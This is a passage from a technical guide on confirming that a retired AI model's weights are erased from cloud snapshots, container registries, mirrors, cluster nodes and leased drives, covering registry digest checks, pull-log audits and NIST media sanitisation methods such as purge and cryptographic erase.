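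Since June 2025, customers have been able to delete an AMI and its snapshots together, but they have to choose this option. Even then, according to AWS's *Deregister an Amazon EC2 AMI*, a snapshot stays if another AMI uses it, and machines already started from the deleted AMI keep running.

Amazon's Recycle Bin can delay deletion further. According to AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS snapshot*, a snapshot that matches one of the account's retention rules moves to the bin instead of being deleted. Nobody can remove it before the retention period ends. AWS's *How do I resolve issues with deleting my Amazon EBS snapshot?* notes that an administrator who tries gets an error that the snapshot "does not exist". The administrator could easily take this as proof that the weights are gone. A separate command lists the bin's contents. The count reaches 60 only when the snapshots behind both disk images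 have left the bin.

Replacing a cloud node is simpler than cleaning it. The company deletes each machine and its disks, then starts a new one from a disk that never held the model. On physical servers, an administrator removes the image, including any pin or lease that protects it, and then checks the content store, the snapshots and any lazy-pulling cache.

It is best to move all pods off a node before cleaning a lazy-pulling cache. In a single trial, Kliukovkin restarted eStargz's background program while a pod was using it. The pod could no longer read its model files and never recovered, although Kubernetes still listed it as running.

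### Checking that the copies are gone

The team checks the registries by requesting every recorded digest from each of them. It should request layers as well as manifests, because a layer can remain after its manifest is deleted. Requesting only the headers shows whether a registry would serve a layer and avoids a 14 GB download. If the team knows of a gzip and a zstd version, it has to look for two manifests and two weights layers, which takes 20 requests across the five registries and mirrors with one repository on each.

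A registry may return "not found" because the repository name is mistyped or the account lacks access. To rule out these causes, the team can first request an image it knows is in the same repository. The operator should also look for the digest in the registry's storage, because a deleted blob stays there until garbage collection.

Checking a mirror for the retired model can create a new copy if a registry still holds the model. GitLab's *Dependency proxy* describes a mirror that looks for a requested blob by digest and, if the blob is missing, fetches it from the outside registry and stores it. The team should therefore confirm that none of the three registries still holds the model before sending any requests to the mirrors.

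Each node needs a disk scan, because an empty image list does not prove that the weights are gone. The scan checks the content store for the layer digests and the snapshots for the weight files. Lazy-pulling caches are harder to search because they store a model in pieces that match neither the layer digest nor the file hash. It is more reliable to empty the whole cache than to search it, and then confirm that the disk space was freed.

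The team should compare the scan results with the cloud provider's or data centre's list of machines, not just the cluster's list of nodes. A server away for repair on the day of the scan would be missing from the cluster's list but could still have the model when it came back.

The team can use the registries' pull logs to check whether the original list of 71 places was complete. It looks up every client that requested the image's manifests or layers and crosses off the ones it knows. Suppose three are left: an engineer's laptop, a test cluster that nobody had listed, and an address outside the company. The engineer can delete the image from the laptop, and the test cluster needs the same treatment as the main one. The outside address may belong to a customer or a thief, so the security team has to investigate it.

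When machines pull an image through a mirror, the source registry's log lists only the mirror, so the team also needs the mirror's logs. Quay's mirroring feature logs every pull from its cache, according to Red Hat, but other products may not. Several machines can also share one internet address, so the number of unknown addresses is only a minimum for the number of unknown machines. If the company served the model for two years but keeps logs for 90 days, it can't identify clients that last pulled the image in the first 21 months.

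### When disks need sanitising

Deleted weights may still be recoverable from a disk. This matters most when the disk is about to leave the company's control, such as when a server lease is ending or a faulty drive is going back to its maker.

The usual reference is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, Special Publication 800-88 from NIST, the US standards institute. The current version, revision 2 (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. NIST's announcement defines sanitising as making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort. For most techniques, the new revision refers readers to the storage standard IEEE 2883, National Security Agency specifications or a standard their own organisation has approved.

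In the July 2025 draft of the revision, Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish three methods by how hard someone might try to recover the data:

| Method | What it should defeat | Can the disk be used again? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, such as overwriting all the space a user can reach | simple recovery through the disk's normal interface | yes |
| Purge, such as a drive's built-in sanitise command | the best laboratory techniques | usually |
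| Destroy, such as melting or incinerating | the best laboratory techniques | no |

Overwriting is a poor choice for flash drives, which most modern servers use, because they move data around to spread the wear and have spare space that ordinary commands can't reach. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 GB of physical storage, of which users can reach 900 GB. The other 124 GB could still hold a whole 14 GB model after someone overwrites the rest.

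The draft also recommends sanitising a whole drive rather than part of it, because data may have spilled into other areas. It allows partial sanitising in some cases, such as when a drive stays in a data centre and still holds other customers' data. By the same reasoning, a company could decide that ordinary deletion is enough on a node that stays in its own cluster, if few people have administrator access and the model is only moderately sensitive.

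Suppose 12 of the 60 nodes are leased GPU servers and the other 48 are cloud machines. Before returning the 12 servers, the company should purge their drives and, if the lease allows it, destroy any drive on which the purge fails. It can't do this for the cloud machines because it has no access to the physical disks. According to the draft, the only workable way to purge data from cloud storage may be cryptographic erase, which means destroying the encryption key.

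Cryptographic erase works only if the disk was encrypted before the weights reached it, because turning on encryption when the model is retired may leave unencrypted data on the disk. The company also has to destroy every copy of the key, including backups. *Storage Security Shake Up*, a presentation from the storage industry association SNIA, lists an IEEE recommended practice for virtualised and cloud storage that is still in development, so more detailed guidance for the cloud may follow.

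### Copies the company cannot check

Some copies are on machines that the company can't search. If a customer has pulled the image into its own registry, the company can only ask the customer to delete it and confirm the deletion in writing. The customer may have its own mirrors, build machines and backups, so the company should send the full list of hashes, not just the image's name.

A search of laptops may miss some copies. A scan can find an image in Docker's storage, but an engineer may have exported it to an archive on an external drive or copied the weight file to a personal account. The company can search for the known file hashes on machines it manages, but not on a former employee's computer.

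An intruder's copy is the hardest to rule out. The registry's log would not show a weight file being copied from a running pod or a stolen disk snapshot. Even if the scans found nothing in any of the 71 places, an intruder could still have the model.
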